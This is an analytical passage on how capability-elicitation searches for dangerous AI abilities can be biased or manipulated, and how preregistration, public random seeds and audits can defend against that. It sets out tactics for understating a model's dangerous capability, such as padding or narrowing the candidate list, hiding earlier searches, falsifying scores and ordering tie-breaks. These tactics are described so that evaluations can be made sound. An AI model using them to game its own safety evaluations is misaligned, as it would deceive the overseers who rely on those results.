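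Staged pruning has a solution that takes less compute. Lourie and colleagues suggest that researchers who use Hyperband fix the stopping thresholds in advance. Usually a configuration survives if it ranks in, say, the top quarter, so its survival depends on how the others did. With a fixed threshold, such as at least three successes in five runs, only its own results matter. The scores are then independent again if the configurations were drawn at random and their runs are independent, though the curve now describes random search with that stopping rule.

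The drawback of this rule is that the evaluator no longer knows in advance how much testing the next round will require. If all 1,440 configurations truly succeed 40% of the time, about 457 pass, and if they all truly succeed 60% of the time, about 983 pass. The top-quarter rule would send 360 to the next round in either case.

### Averages from an adaptive search

An adaptive search also distorts the average score of each configuration, often in the opposite direction from selection inflation. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a search gives more runs to options that are doing well, the average of each option tends to be too low. Extra runs bring the average of a configuration with a lucky start back towards the truth, but a configuration with an unlucky start gets few or no further runs, so its average stays low.

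In their simplest example, a search runs two configurations once each and gives a third run to the one that did better, or to the first if they tie. If both truly succeed half the time, the expected average for each is only 43.75%. In longer simulations, with 8 to 40 runs divided among two or five options, the estimates were too low by 0.25 to 0.37 standard deviations of a single result. When a search always chose the current leader, its estimates were still about 0.2 standard deviations too low after 1,000 runs, because it had abandoned some options after an unlucky start. When a search made one choice in ten at random, the bias essentially disappeared as the number of runs grew.

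This result is compatible with the winner's curse because the two concern different averages. Nie and colleagues consider an option chosen before the search begins, while the winner's curse affects whichever option looks best afterwards. In a single search, the scores of most configurations can be too low while the winner's is too high.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners. They show that favouring successful options during the search pushes averages down, but that stopping the search on a good result, or choosing an option because it did well, pushes them up. Suppose an evaluator alternates between two configurations and stops at the first success of one of them. If that configuration's true success rate is μ, its expected average is

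μ × ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ).

With a true rate of 40%, the result is 61%. When all three effects are present, their total can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported winner's average is always too high for one well-known algorithm that searches for the best option, but left open whether this holds for other algorithms.

An evaluator who publishes the results of an adaptive search should therefore be careful with every average in the table. This includes the overall success rate across all runs, because the search favoured the stronger configurations.

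Nie and colleagues tested several corrections. One pairs each run that guides the search with a second, independent run and uses only the second runs for the estimates. This removes the bias but leaves half the runs out of the estimates, and it slightly increased the average squared error in most of their tests. Another adjusts for the rule the search uses to make its choices. It removed more than 80% of the bias and usually reduced the error too, but it requires knowing the exact rule and adding some randomness to each choice, so the evaluator has to plan for it before the search begins.

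If only the winner's score matters, it is simpler to finish the search, pick the winner and then run it on held-out tasks, with the number of runs fixed beforehand.

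## How the choice of the candidate list can decide the result

An evaluator who runs every configuration on the candidate list and reports every score can still influence the result by choosing what goes on the list. Suppose they want a low score and suspect that the multi-agent scaffold is the strongest of the five. Readers will notice 288 missing rows if the evaluator drops it after publishing the list, but if they never list it, they can promise and deliver 1,152 rows and still meet all four conditions.

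People who favour exhaustive coverage know about this problem but think it is tolerable. Bell and colleagues concede that the choice of search space "is itself a choice". They argue that setting a range for each option is still more principled than picking individual points, because it makes the researcher's assumptions explicit and lets others extend the range later. A sceptic would answer that a complete table looks authoritative even if its author left out everything inconvenient. The best-documented example comes from outside elicitation, in a dispute about how to train neural networks.

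### Adam and SGD

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and a setting called the learning rate scales each move. Adam, a popular alternative, also divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. It adds a small constant called epsilon, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

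In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that SGD did better than Adam and similar methods in several experiments. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated one of these experiments, which trains a network to sort small images into ten classes. When they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD beat Adam, as Wilson and colleagues had found, and so did Heavy Ball, a version of SGD that carries over part of the previous step. When they also varied Adam's epsilon setting, all three methods did about equally well at their best settings. The choice of grid therefore decided whether the experiment supported or contradicted the claim that SGD beats Adam, though neither grid showed Adam beating SGD.

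Cooper and colleagues trained the network five times at each setting, and they point out that statistical significance did not prevent the choice of grid from deciding the result. The results from each grid are repeatable, so anyone who reran only one grid would reach the same conclusion.

They were also certain of the outcome before they ran anything. If epsilon is very large, the running measure hardly affects the divisor, and Adam takes almost the same steps as Heavy Ball once the learning rate is scaled up to match. Their search ended with values of epsilon between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², at least eighteen orders of magnitude above the default. Somebody who understands a system well enough can therefore write a list that leads to a chosen conclusion without seeing any results, and publishing the list in advance does not prevent this.

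The two grids differ because of a judgement about which settings are reasonable. Adam with such a large epsilon may not really be Adam, but excluding it for that reason would itself be that judgement. Elicitation has similar cases, such as the galaxy prompt, which was so detailed that it arguably did part of the agent's work.

A more ordinary change to the candidate list can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues trained a small language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, another variant of SGD. Nesterov did better when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Neither grid would look suspicious in a published paper.

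### A map with edges

Bell and colleagues objected that one setting where Adam catches up is weak evidence of which method is better in general. They therefore tried to compare the methods across the whole range of settings, using the same kind of network and the same images. They trained the network with both methods at 96 combinations of learning rate and epsilon, then fitted their surrogate model to the differences in accuracy. SGD (with momentum, as in Heavy Ball) did better across a broad middle band of learning rates. Adam did better at low learning rates and probably at very high ones, where the estimates were less certain. Learning rate alone accounted for about 99% of the variation, and epsilon for almost none.

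Bell and colleagues concluded that the learning rate determines which method wins, and that epsilon is unlikely to be worth tuning on a small budget. This seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues, but Bell and colleagues varied epsilon only between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁴, and the values that made the difference for Cooper and colleagues were at least fourteen orders of magnitude larger. Bell and colleagues also gave both methods the same learning rate at each point, while Cooper and colleagues compared each method at its own best settings.

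So even a careful study of which choices matter holds only for the ranges it tested. An evaluator who tested token budgets between 100,000 and 1 million on hard hacking tasks might correctly find that the budget hardly affects the score within that range. But in AISI's tests, models solved some hard hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens.

### An adversary with a time budget

Cooper and colleagues wanted a procedure that nobody could manipulate to reach the conclusion they preferred. To define one, they imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that tries to deceive a reader about which method is better. The demon may run any permitted search with any settings and any random seed. It may also delete the logs (complete records) of searches whose results it dislikes before showing the reader the rest. It is limited by a time budget t and by a random number generator that it cannot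 control. It can pick a seed but cannot know beforehand which numbers that seed will produce.

Cooper and colleagues use the demon to represent the worst case, not to describe how researchers behave. A procedure that withstands the demon also withstands an honest researcher's bad luck.

They call a procedure t-non-deceptive if, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

Here Bp means that the reader concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring this about in an expected time of at most t. Under the formula, the demon cannot have both such a strategy for making the reader conclude p and another for not-p. Allowing a free choice between the two Adam grids violates this condition.

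One defence that works for any procedure is for the reader to accept p only if the evidence supports it and no demon with budget t could have produced evidence for not-p. Cooper and colleagues give a short logical proof that nobody can get such a reader to accept both p and not-p. They admit that the defence may be impractical, since the reader would have to know what every search within budget t could show.

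### Splitting a random search into groups

For random search, they propose a defence that a reader can carry out:

1. The researcher tests K × R randomly drawn configurations and records them in a single log.
2. The reader splits the log into R groups of K configurations.
3. The reader draws a conclusion from each group separately.
4. The reader accepts only what all R groups support, and otherwise concludes nothing.

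The reason this works is clearest when the demon has to draw from one fixed distribution. No group can support both p and not-p, so at least one of the two has no more than an even chance of support in any group. The demon can establish that claim only if all R groups support it, and the probability of that is at most 1 in 2ᴿ. With 60 configurations in ten groups of six, the demon would need at least 1,024 attempts on average, which would cost about $61 million at $60,000 an attempt.

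The theorem that Cooper and colleagues prove also lets the demon choose the distribution, with one key restriction. No set of configurations may be more than e^γ times as probable under one permitted distribution as under another. The procedure is then t-non-deceptive if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K),

with t measured in configurations tested. The number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's budget, so an honest researcher can defend against a demon with far more resources. But the restriction matters a great deal. If one permitted distribution can make some configurations twice as probable as another does, e^γ is 2, and with groups of six the formula requires eight times as many groups.

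If only one of two evaluators includes a scaffold in their list, configurations with that scaffold have a positive probability under that list and zero under the other. No finite γ covers that difference, so the theorem gives no protection. It doesn't cover the original dispute about Adam either, because one search fixed epsilon and the other varied it. The defence still works against lucky draws, discarded logs and moderate changes in how often each option comes up.

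Cooper and colleagues also do not guarantee that a defended conclusion is true. In the running example, 72 of the 1,440 configurations are above the level that requires safeguards. Suppose the reader splits a sample of 60 into ten groups of six and takes each group without such a configuration as evidence that the list contains none. All ten groups support this false claim in 4.3% of samples, so a demon needs about 23 attempts, which cost $1.4 million. Getting all ten groups to support the truth takes more than half a million attempts, because each group has only a 27% chance of including one of the 72. A demon with $2 million can therefore lead the reader only to the false claim, which counts as defended because the demon cannot also get the reader to accept the opposite.

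### The defence in practice

Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule when they tested it on Adam. They collected 200 logs for each of the three methods. A program drew 11 logs at random, took their majority conclusion and repeated this 10,000 times. The reader accepts a conclusion if enough of the 10,000 majority conclusions match it.

| Claim | Majorities against it | 75% needed | 80% needed | 90% needed |
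|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD beats Adam | 78.8% | reject | no conclusion | no conclusion |
| Heavy Ball beats Adam | 83.2% | reject | reject | no conclusion |

With a threshold of 75%, the reader rejects the claim that SGD beats Adam, but concludes nothing if the threshold is 80%. The choice of threshold can therefore also decide the result, and Cooper and colleagues leave researchers to set one that suits their task.

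The original rule, which requires every group to agree, would probably have led to no conclusion. If the logs are independent and about 62% of single comparisons go against the claim, a majority of 11 comparisons goes against it 78.8% of the time, but all 11 do so only about once in 200 draws. The theorem doesn't cover the relaxed rule, which requires only a majority.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether the wider range for epsilon was fair. Before the final search, Cooper and colleagues moved the range towards the values where Adam did best, and stopped when its accuracy began to fall. All the logs for Adam then came from the region where it behaves like Heavy Ball, so the 78.8% measures how stable the conclusion is within that region. Many of the Heavy Ball runs ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, while others reached 92%. Heavy Ball's poor result therefore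 probably reflects how often it failed as well as how accurate it is when it works.

### Padding and narrowing the list

An evaluator can lower some results by padding the list with weak options, without leaving anything out. Suppose the evaluator adds 12 plausible but rather vague prompts to the original 12. Configurations with the new prompts score 20 points lower on average, with the same spread, and none reaches the level that requires safeguards. The table shows how adding 12 or 36 such prompts affects the true scores.

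| Prompts | Configurations | Median, full grid | Highest score, full grid | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one above the level | Typical best score in a sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,440 | 40% | 72% | 96% | 63% |
| 24 | 2,880 | 30% | 72% | 78% | 60% |
| 48 | 5,760 | 24% | 72% | 53% | 57% |

Padding the candidate list with weak options can't lower the highest score in a full grid, because the evaluator still has to run the strongest configuration. It does lower the median, but padding the list to 48 prompts raises the cost of the grid from $1.44 million to $5.76 million. A random sample of 60 costs $60,000 however long the list is, so padding adds no cost and lowers both the average and the best score found. The main attraction of sampling was that evaluators have no financial reason to leave reasonable options off the list, but this also means they have no financial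 reason to leave off weak ones.

Searches and staged pruning are affected less, because they soon stop spending money on weak configurations. Staged pruning still has to run every added configuration five times in the first round, so doubling the list adds $14,400 to the cost of that round.

Padding the candidate list can also raise results. A company could add a dozen light rewordings of its best prompt, which would raise the median and make the model look dependable. A rule against duplicates, like the one for multiverse analyses, would help, although two prompts can differ in wording and still be much the same.

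Narrowing the list can lower the highest score instead. If all 72 configurations above the level use the multi-agent scaffold, a list without that scaffold contains none of them. The evaluator saves $288,000 and can truthfully report that none of the 1,152 configurations on the list reached the level. The median falls by less than a point, so a reader who looked only at typical performance would have no reason to suspect a problem.

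A reader with the full grid can undo padding by deleting the rows with useless prompts and recalculating the median, but can't recover scores for a scaffold the evaluator never ran. For a dangerous capability, a candidate list that is too long is therefore usually a smaller problem than one that is too short, at least when the evaluator runs the whole list.

### The argument over 3.6 billion estimates

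In statistics, the fiercest recent argument has been about a list that was arguably too long. The study of political science by Ganslmeier and Vlandas produced about 3.6 billion estimates. Some accounts call these specifications, but a single regression yields several estimates, and the analysis of welfare states took about 396 million regressions. It combined

262,143 × 7 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 396,360,216

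options. The factors are the possible sets of explanatory variables, groups of countries, periods, measures of generosity, ways of allowing for lasting differences between countries or years, and ways of calculating standard errors.

Most of the 18 explanatory variables were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all had many significant estimates, both positive and negative. Ganslmeier and Vlandas concluded that findings in this field are much more fragile than people had assumed. The results depended more on the choice of countries and years, and on how they measured the outcome, than on the control variables.

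They expected the objection that many of these regressions were bad. In one check, they dropped every regression in which the variable of interest had a correlation above 0.5 with another variable. In another, they kept only the best-fitting 10%. The results hardly changed. They also recognised that running every model lets in errors, while selecting a subset gives researchers back the freedom to pick.

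In a published letter, Katrin Auspurg argues that a few carefully chosen models test robustness better than "billions of regressions". According to LMU Munich's summary, she also objects to combining options mechanically and then selecting models by fit. A good fit does not show that a model is justified. For example, a regression on the causes of welfare spending may fit very well because it controls for an effect of that spending. Linde and colleagues report in *IPMAN* that the estimates became more stable when Auspurg removed most of the specifications she considered unjustified.

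Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, argue that scholars disagree about which modelling choices are justified. The method Auspurg prefers for handling differences between countries can make bias worse. Leaving out a control variable can bias a result, but so can including the wrong one. Scholars also haven't settled whether a theory about trade unions and welfare should apply to all rich countries, to the European Union or only to Western Europe, or which of several competing indices measures democracy best. They add that even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the coefficients for union density are statistically insignificant. In their view, narrowing the list before the analysis risks excluding by assumption the uncertainty that the analysis is meant to measure.

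Both sides have a point, since results can become more stable after filtering and still be mostly insignificant. But the 65% is weaker evidence of fragility than it sounds, because a real effect often fails to reach significance in a small group of countries over a short period. The 65% also depends on the list, just as the median does in the padding example. A long list of analyses doesn't automatically make every finding look doubtful. The same method found quite stable results on a fourth topic, trust in institutions, where the samples were much larger.

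Linde and colleagues cite critics who describe multiverse analyses as "flooding the zone" and "manufacturing of doubt" when the analyses ignore the choices behind each estimate. They also warn that the most common result in a multiverse is not the most likely to be true. An evaluator who pads the candidate list until the share of configurations above a safety threshold falls from 5% to 1.25% has not shown that the model is less dangerous.

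The argument applies only partly to elicitation. An unjustified regression can produce an effect that doesn't exist, but a badly written prompt can only hide a model's ability. A high score from an odd configuration is therefore still evidence of ability, unless the prompt gave away the answer or the scoring was faulty. Auspurg's kind of filter is more useful for estimating averages than for finding the most a model can do.

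### Who should write the list

The obvious remedy is to have other people write the list or add to it. Evidence from the social sciences suggests that they would make different choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. The analysts were choosing how to analyse data, not which elicitation options to list, but if independent experts differ this much, one expert's list probably omits options that others would consider obvious.

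Combining candidate lists makes a full grid more expensive but doesn't change the cost of a random sample of fixed size. If a second team adds six prompts and two scaffolds, the grid in the running example grows to 18 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 3,024 configurations and costs about $3 million.

The developer and a critic could instead write separate lists. The evaluator would draw 30 configurations from each and report the two sets of results separately, so if the developer padded their list with weak prompts, this would affect only the results from that list. If the critic knows the subject well enough that 10% of their configurations are above the level, 30 draws have a 96% chance of including at least one. Nobody seems to have tested this in capability elicitation, and critics with the necessary expertise may be hard to find.

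A critic could also cheat, for example by listing a prompt that contains most of the solution. An arbiter would have to remove such options before any results exist, and the dispute between Auspurg and her opponents shows how easily that can turn into an argument about what is reasonable. It might help to let the arbiter remove an option only on a few grounds, such as that it leaks answers, cannot run or duplicates another.

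Cooper and colleagues suggest extending each range until performance starts to get worse, a remedy that needs no second party. An evaluator can do this with a token budget or a temperature. By that standard, even AISI's limit of 50 million tokens was too low, because scores were still rising at that point. The rule doesn't help with prompts and scaffolds, which have no natural order and so no range to extend.

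Evaluators can also make narrower claims. Cooper and colleagues note that Wilson and colleagues might have avoided the contradiction by limiting their claim to small values of epsilon. Similarly, a developer could say that the model stayed below the safeguards level in 1,152 configurations using four named scaffolds, rather than that the model lacks the capability. A regulator who knows of a fifth scaffold could then ask the developer to test it.

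## What an outsider needs in order to check a partial search

A reader can check a full grid by comparing the results with a list that the evaluator published beforehand. In a partial search, a random draw or earlier results determine which configurations run, so the evaluator can't list them in advance but can publish the procedure for choosing them. Supporters of partial search think this is just as good, because a fully specified procedure leaves the evaluator no more freedom than a list does. Sceptics reply that anyone can check a list by counting, whereas checking a procedure takes code, complete records and some trust that the records are true.

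*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for AI evaluations that borrows from medicine and psychology. In medicine, most regulators must approve a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. In psychology, many researchers register a plan by uploading it to a time-stamped public repository before they collect data. They can keep the plan hidden until they choose to release it, so registration need not reveal a sensitive test.

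### A seed that nobody could choose

For a random sample, the plan has to contain the numbered list, the sample size and the program that turns a seed into a draw. It can't simply name the seed, because the evaluator could have tried several seeds first and kept the most convenient one.

The remedy is to make the seed depend on both a commitment by the evaluator and a random number that somebody else publishes later. The commitment uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. These techniques are standard in cryptography, but using them in elicitation is only a suggestion here.

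1. The evaluator writes a file with the 1,440 numbered configurations, the sample size of 60, the program for the draw, and the source and exact time of a future random number. The file also includes a long string of random characters, so that nobody can discover its contents by hashing guesses.
2. The evaluator publishes the file's hash in a time-stamped register.
3. At the stated time, the public source publishes its number. The source could be a national lottery or a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed intervals.
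4. The evaluator joins the hash to the public number, hashes the result and uses that as the seed. The program then draws the 60 configurations.
5. The evaluator publishes the file along with the results. Anyone can hash it, compare the string with the registered one, recompute the seed and repeat the draw.

Without the public number, the evaluator could pick a convenient seed before committing to it. Without the hash, they could wait for the number, see that it selects rows 17, 203 and 988, and put weak configurations in those rows. The number must also come from a source the evaluator can't influence, so a figure from their own website doesn't qualify.

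An evaluator could still register hashes of 20 differently ordered lists, wait for the random number, and reveal only the list that produces the sample that suits them best. A hash reveals nothing about its list, so the other 19 would look like unrelated entries. A register that requires every entry to name the evaluator, the model and the test would make the extra entries visible. It would also expose an evaluator who dislikes a draw and starts again, because the first entry would remain without results, like a missing row in a full grid. An evaluator could get around this by registering under another name, but otherwise an outsider can check a random sample about as well as a full grid.

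### What the other methods have to register

The other methods need longer plans. The table shows what each one adds to the candidate list.

| Method | Registered before the first run | Published with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | sample size, program for the draw, source and time of the random number | the registered file and every score |
| Fitted model | how to choose the runs, the model's form, treatment of failed runs | number of runs behind every score, with predicted scores marked |
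| Adaptive search | code, starting points, acquisition rule, minimum budget, stopping rule | every run, in order |
| Staged pruning | runs per round, cut-offs, tie-breaking order, treatment of crashes | every run, including those of dropped configurations |

For a fitted model, a column with the number of runs behind each score would prevent most misunderstandings. In the running example, 60 rows would show 500 runs and 1,380 would show none. The column should add up to 30,000, which is almost as easy to check as the number of rows.

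To check an adaptive search, an outsider needs its code as well as a description, because two programs that both use expected improvement can break ties differently and choose different configurations. The starting points matter because a cautious search may never get far from them, so it is safer to draw them with the public random number. A minimum budget prevents the evaluator from giving up while scores are still low, and a stopping rule prevents them from quitting at the first lucky success. A plan might require at least 60 configurations and then end the search once 20 in a row have failed to raise the best score by a point. Before the real runs, an outsider could feed the program invented scores and simulated crashes to see whether it always makes a definite choice.

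For staged pruning, the tie-breaking order is easy to overlook. In the earlier example with a single strong configuration, the first round eliminates that configuration about 42% of the time if ties are broken at random. An evaluator who suspected which one it was could raise this to about 66% by putting it last, without breaking any rule in the plan. The public random number can also set the tie-breaking order. If the evaluator then publishes the scores of all 1,435 configurations that didn't reach the final, a reader can sort the first-round scores, apply the order and confirm that the same 360 advance.

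Registering a search plan is more useful if an expert reads it before the runs start and can object to it, because a precise plan can still describe a weak search.

### Recomputing choices and repeating runs

An outsider can run the registered code on the recorded scores and check that it makes the same choices as the original search. This requires almost no computation and no access to the AI model. However, the evaluator has to preserve the software versions, because a tiny numerical difference can reverse a choice between options with close scores.

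But this check shows only that the choices follow from the recorded scores. Suppose an evaluator records 8 successes in 20 runs for a configuration that really had 12. The false score may lead the search away from that configuration, and every later choice will still pass the check. In a full grid, the same false entry would spoil only one row. The evaluator can offer some protection by publishing a hash of the log after every batch of runs, which prevents them from changing an early score after seeing where the search led, but they could still enter a false score in the first place.

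To catch false scores, the outsider has to run the AI model again. Repeating 10 of 60 configurations, with 500 runs each, costs $10,000. If three of the 60 scores are false, ten configurations picked at random include at least one of the three about 43% of the time. The outsider should pick the ten with a new public random number after the evaluator has published the scores, so that nobody can know beforehand which scores are safe to falsify. Small falsifications would still go undetected, because the scores from two sets of 500 runs can easily differ by 5 or 6 points by chance.

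An outsider who repeats an entire adaptive search and gets a different result learns very little about whether the original evaluator cheated, because honest searches can also end in different places. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Suppose a search makes ten close choices, each with a one-in-eight chance of going the wrong way. A second search would agree with the first on any one choice about 78% of the time, but would agree on all ten only about 8% of the time.

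The service may also have changed in the meantime. According to the Network, providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by allowing different context lengths or using different quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Providers can also change these settings later, and the effect may be hard to detect from overall scores. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published ones to catch such problems. If the results don't match, however, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the service changed or the report was false.

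Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders cannot repeat any part of the search. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it important, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that evaluators keep access to a model after a newer one has replaced it. They add that this access makes it harder for developers to cherry-pick runs. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, although a badly configured copy may perform worse than the original. Even when the model is gone, an outsider can grade saved outputs again with a different judge.

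### Searches that are missing from the record

Even a perfect log of one search can't show that it was the only search. An evaluator could run three searches, keep a complete log of each and publish only the log of the search with the lowest score. An outsider could recompute every choice in that log and find nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine an adversary who can also delete inconvenient logs.

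Registration helps only if it comes before the search. Carro and colleagues warn of covert "post-registration", in which someone registers a plan for a study they have already finished. They argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers can ask for changes, and even a minor change can mean the finished study no longer matches its plan. The public random number is a stricter safeguard. If a search's starting points depend on a number that a beacon publishes on 1 March, the evaluator can't have run that search before then.

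Someone who registers a search can still have run a different one earlier and learned from it. If they privately found that the multi-agent scaffold was the strongest, they can leave it off the list of configurations to search, then register the new search and run it as registered.

The provider's usage records, which it needs for billing, might reveal some of these hidden searches. If the registered search took 30,000 runs but the evaluator's account shows enough usage for about 90,000, the evaluator would have to explain the rest. Some excess is normal, because evaluators also debug their software and may use the same account for other projects. The Network recommends tagging every log as debugging, development or final test, which would make the excess easier to explain. The provider could release only the totals, so that nobody has to disclose prompts.

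This is only a proposal, and it has obvious weaknesses. An evaluator can open a second account or buy access through another company, and running an open-weight model on its own machines produces no bill. Smaller repeats may be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Running the first pruning round twice, for example, adds only 7,200 runs, or 23%, to the planned 31,140. The biggest weakness is that a developer testing its own model is also the provider, so it would be vouching for itself when a low score would benefit it most. An independent auditor would have to inspect the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues describe audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. They suggest these to protect developers from leaks by outside evaluators, but an auditor could use similar trails to look for searches that a developer has not reported.

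Outside evaluators have an easier way to show that they haven't discarded anything. If they register the plan before the developer gives them access to an unreleased model, they can't already have searched that model. The developer can then confirm when access began and how much they used the model in total.

### What current guidance asks for

The Network calls preregistration best practice and recommends doing it before evaluators begin to set up the model for testing. Evaluators would by then have documented, reviewed and approved the experiments, and drafted the reports of the results. The guide, the Network's first, dates from July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

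The Network also wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. They should keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in the test environment, and separate logs for any language model that grades the answers. They should also note the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the scoring rules and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. An outsider could recompute most of a search from these records, but evaluators who keep them may not publish them. A list of settings discarded during one search also wouldn't show whether the evaluator had discarded an entire earlier search.

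The guide does not settle whether a registered partial search is good enough either, because the Network treats the status of cheaper evaluations as an open question. It also leaves open which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should follow first.

American guidance was still provisional when the Network finished its guide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, had written an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, and wrote that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The Network's guide builds on the initial draft's principles for designing a test (comparability, conditions close to real use, and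 control of costs) and refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on elicitation.

PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators register their goals, design and plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect any data. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report explaining every deviation from the plan. Carro and colleagues consider deviations completely acceptable if the evaluator can explain them clearly, and suggest using version control to record changes to the plan. The registration can be public, or the evaluator can share it only with a review board or another secure third party.

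Letting evaluators depart from a registered plan if they explain the change works better for a random sample than for a search. Repairing one configuration in a random sample affects one row. But altering a search's acquisition rule after 20 of 60 configurations can change which 40 run next, and readers can't learn from an explanation what the registered search would have found. A careful evaluator would finish the registered search and report the altered one separately.

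There is also little evidence yet of how PREP-Eval works in practice. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on five reconstructions of existing studies and one hypothetical example. They acknowledge that someone will need to maintain a repository of registrations. They expect the protocol to be most valuable when results serve as evidence, as in an audit, but think it is a poor fit for very short timelines and purely exploratory work.

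### What outside evaluators can inspect

Outside evaluators often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues report having one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A short window limits an adaptive search more than a random sample. The evaluator can test all 60 configurations of a random sample at the same time, but in a search that picks one configuration at a time, each result has to come in before the next pick. Testing 60 configurations one after another leaves 2.8 hours for each in a week, or about 11 hours in 20 business days.

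How much an outsider can check also depends on what the developer discloses about its own tests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels, and the last column shows how they apply to a partial search.

| Disclosure | What the outside evaluator receives | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | statements about the internal tests, such as whether any results conflicted and which elicitation techniques the developer used | almost nothing about how the search proceeded |
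| Substantial | a description of the methods, how often the developer ran the tests, sample sizes and confidence intervals | whether the search had roughly the registered size |
| Comprehensive | full internal reports, including methods, thresholds and results, and transcripts of adversarial tests | the search's choices, if the reports include every run |

At the minimal level, a developer may give the evaluator only a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement makes it harder for a developer to hide a conflicting result without lying, but METR could not have used it to check which configurations OpenAI had tried. Even at the comprehensive level, the evaluator sees only the reports the developer provides.

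Which runs an outsider can repeat also depends on the depth of access. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, a deeper category. In the running example, an evaluator with black-box access could repeat only the 360 configurations that use the original model, unless the developer supplied the fine-tuned variants.

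Developers have reason to limit disclosure. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed transcripts may reveal information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest redacting sensitive details not central to the results, restricting the most dangerous reports to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. A regulator or contracted evaluator might then be able to recompute a search, although the public could not. If the developer published a hash of the complete log, the inspectors could at least confirm publicly that they had all examined the same log.
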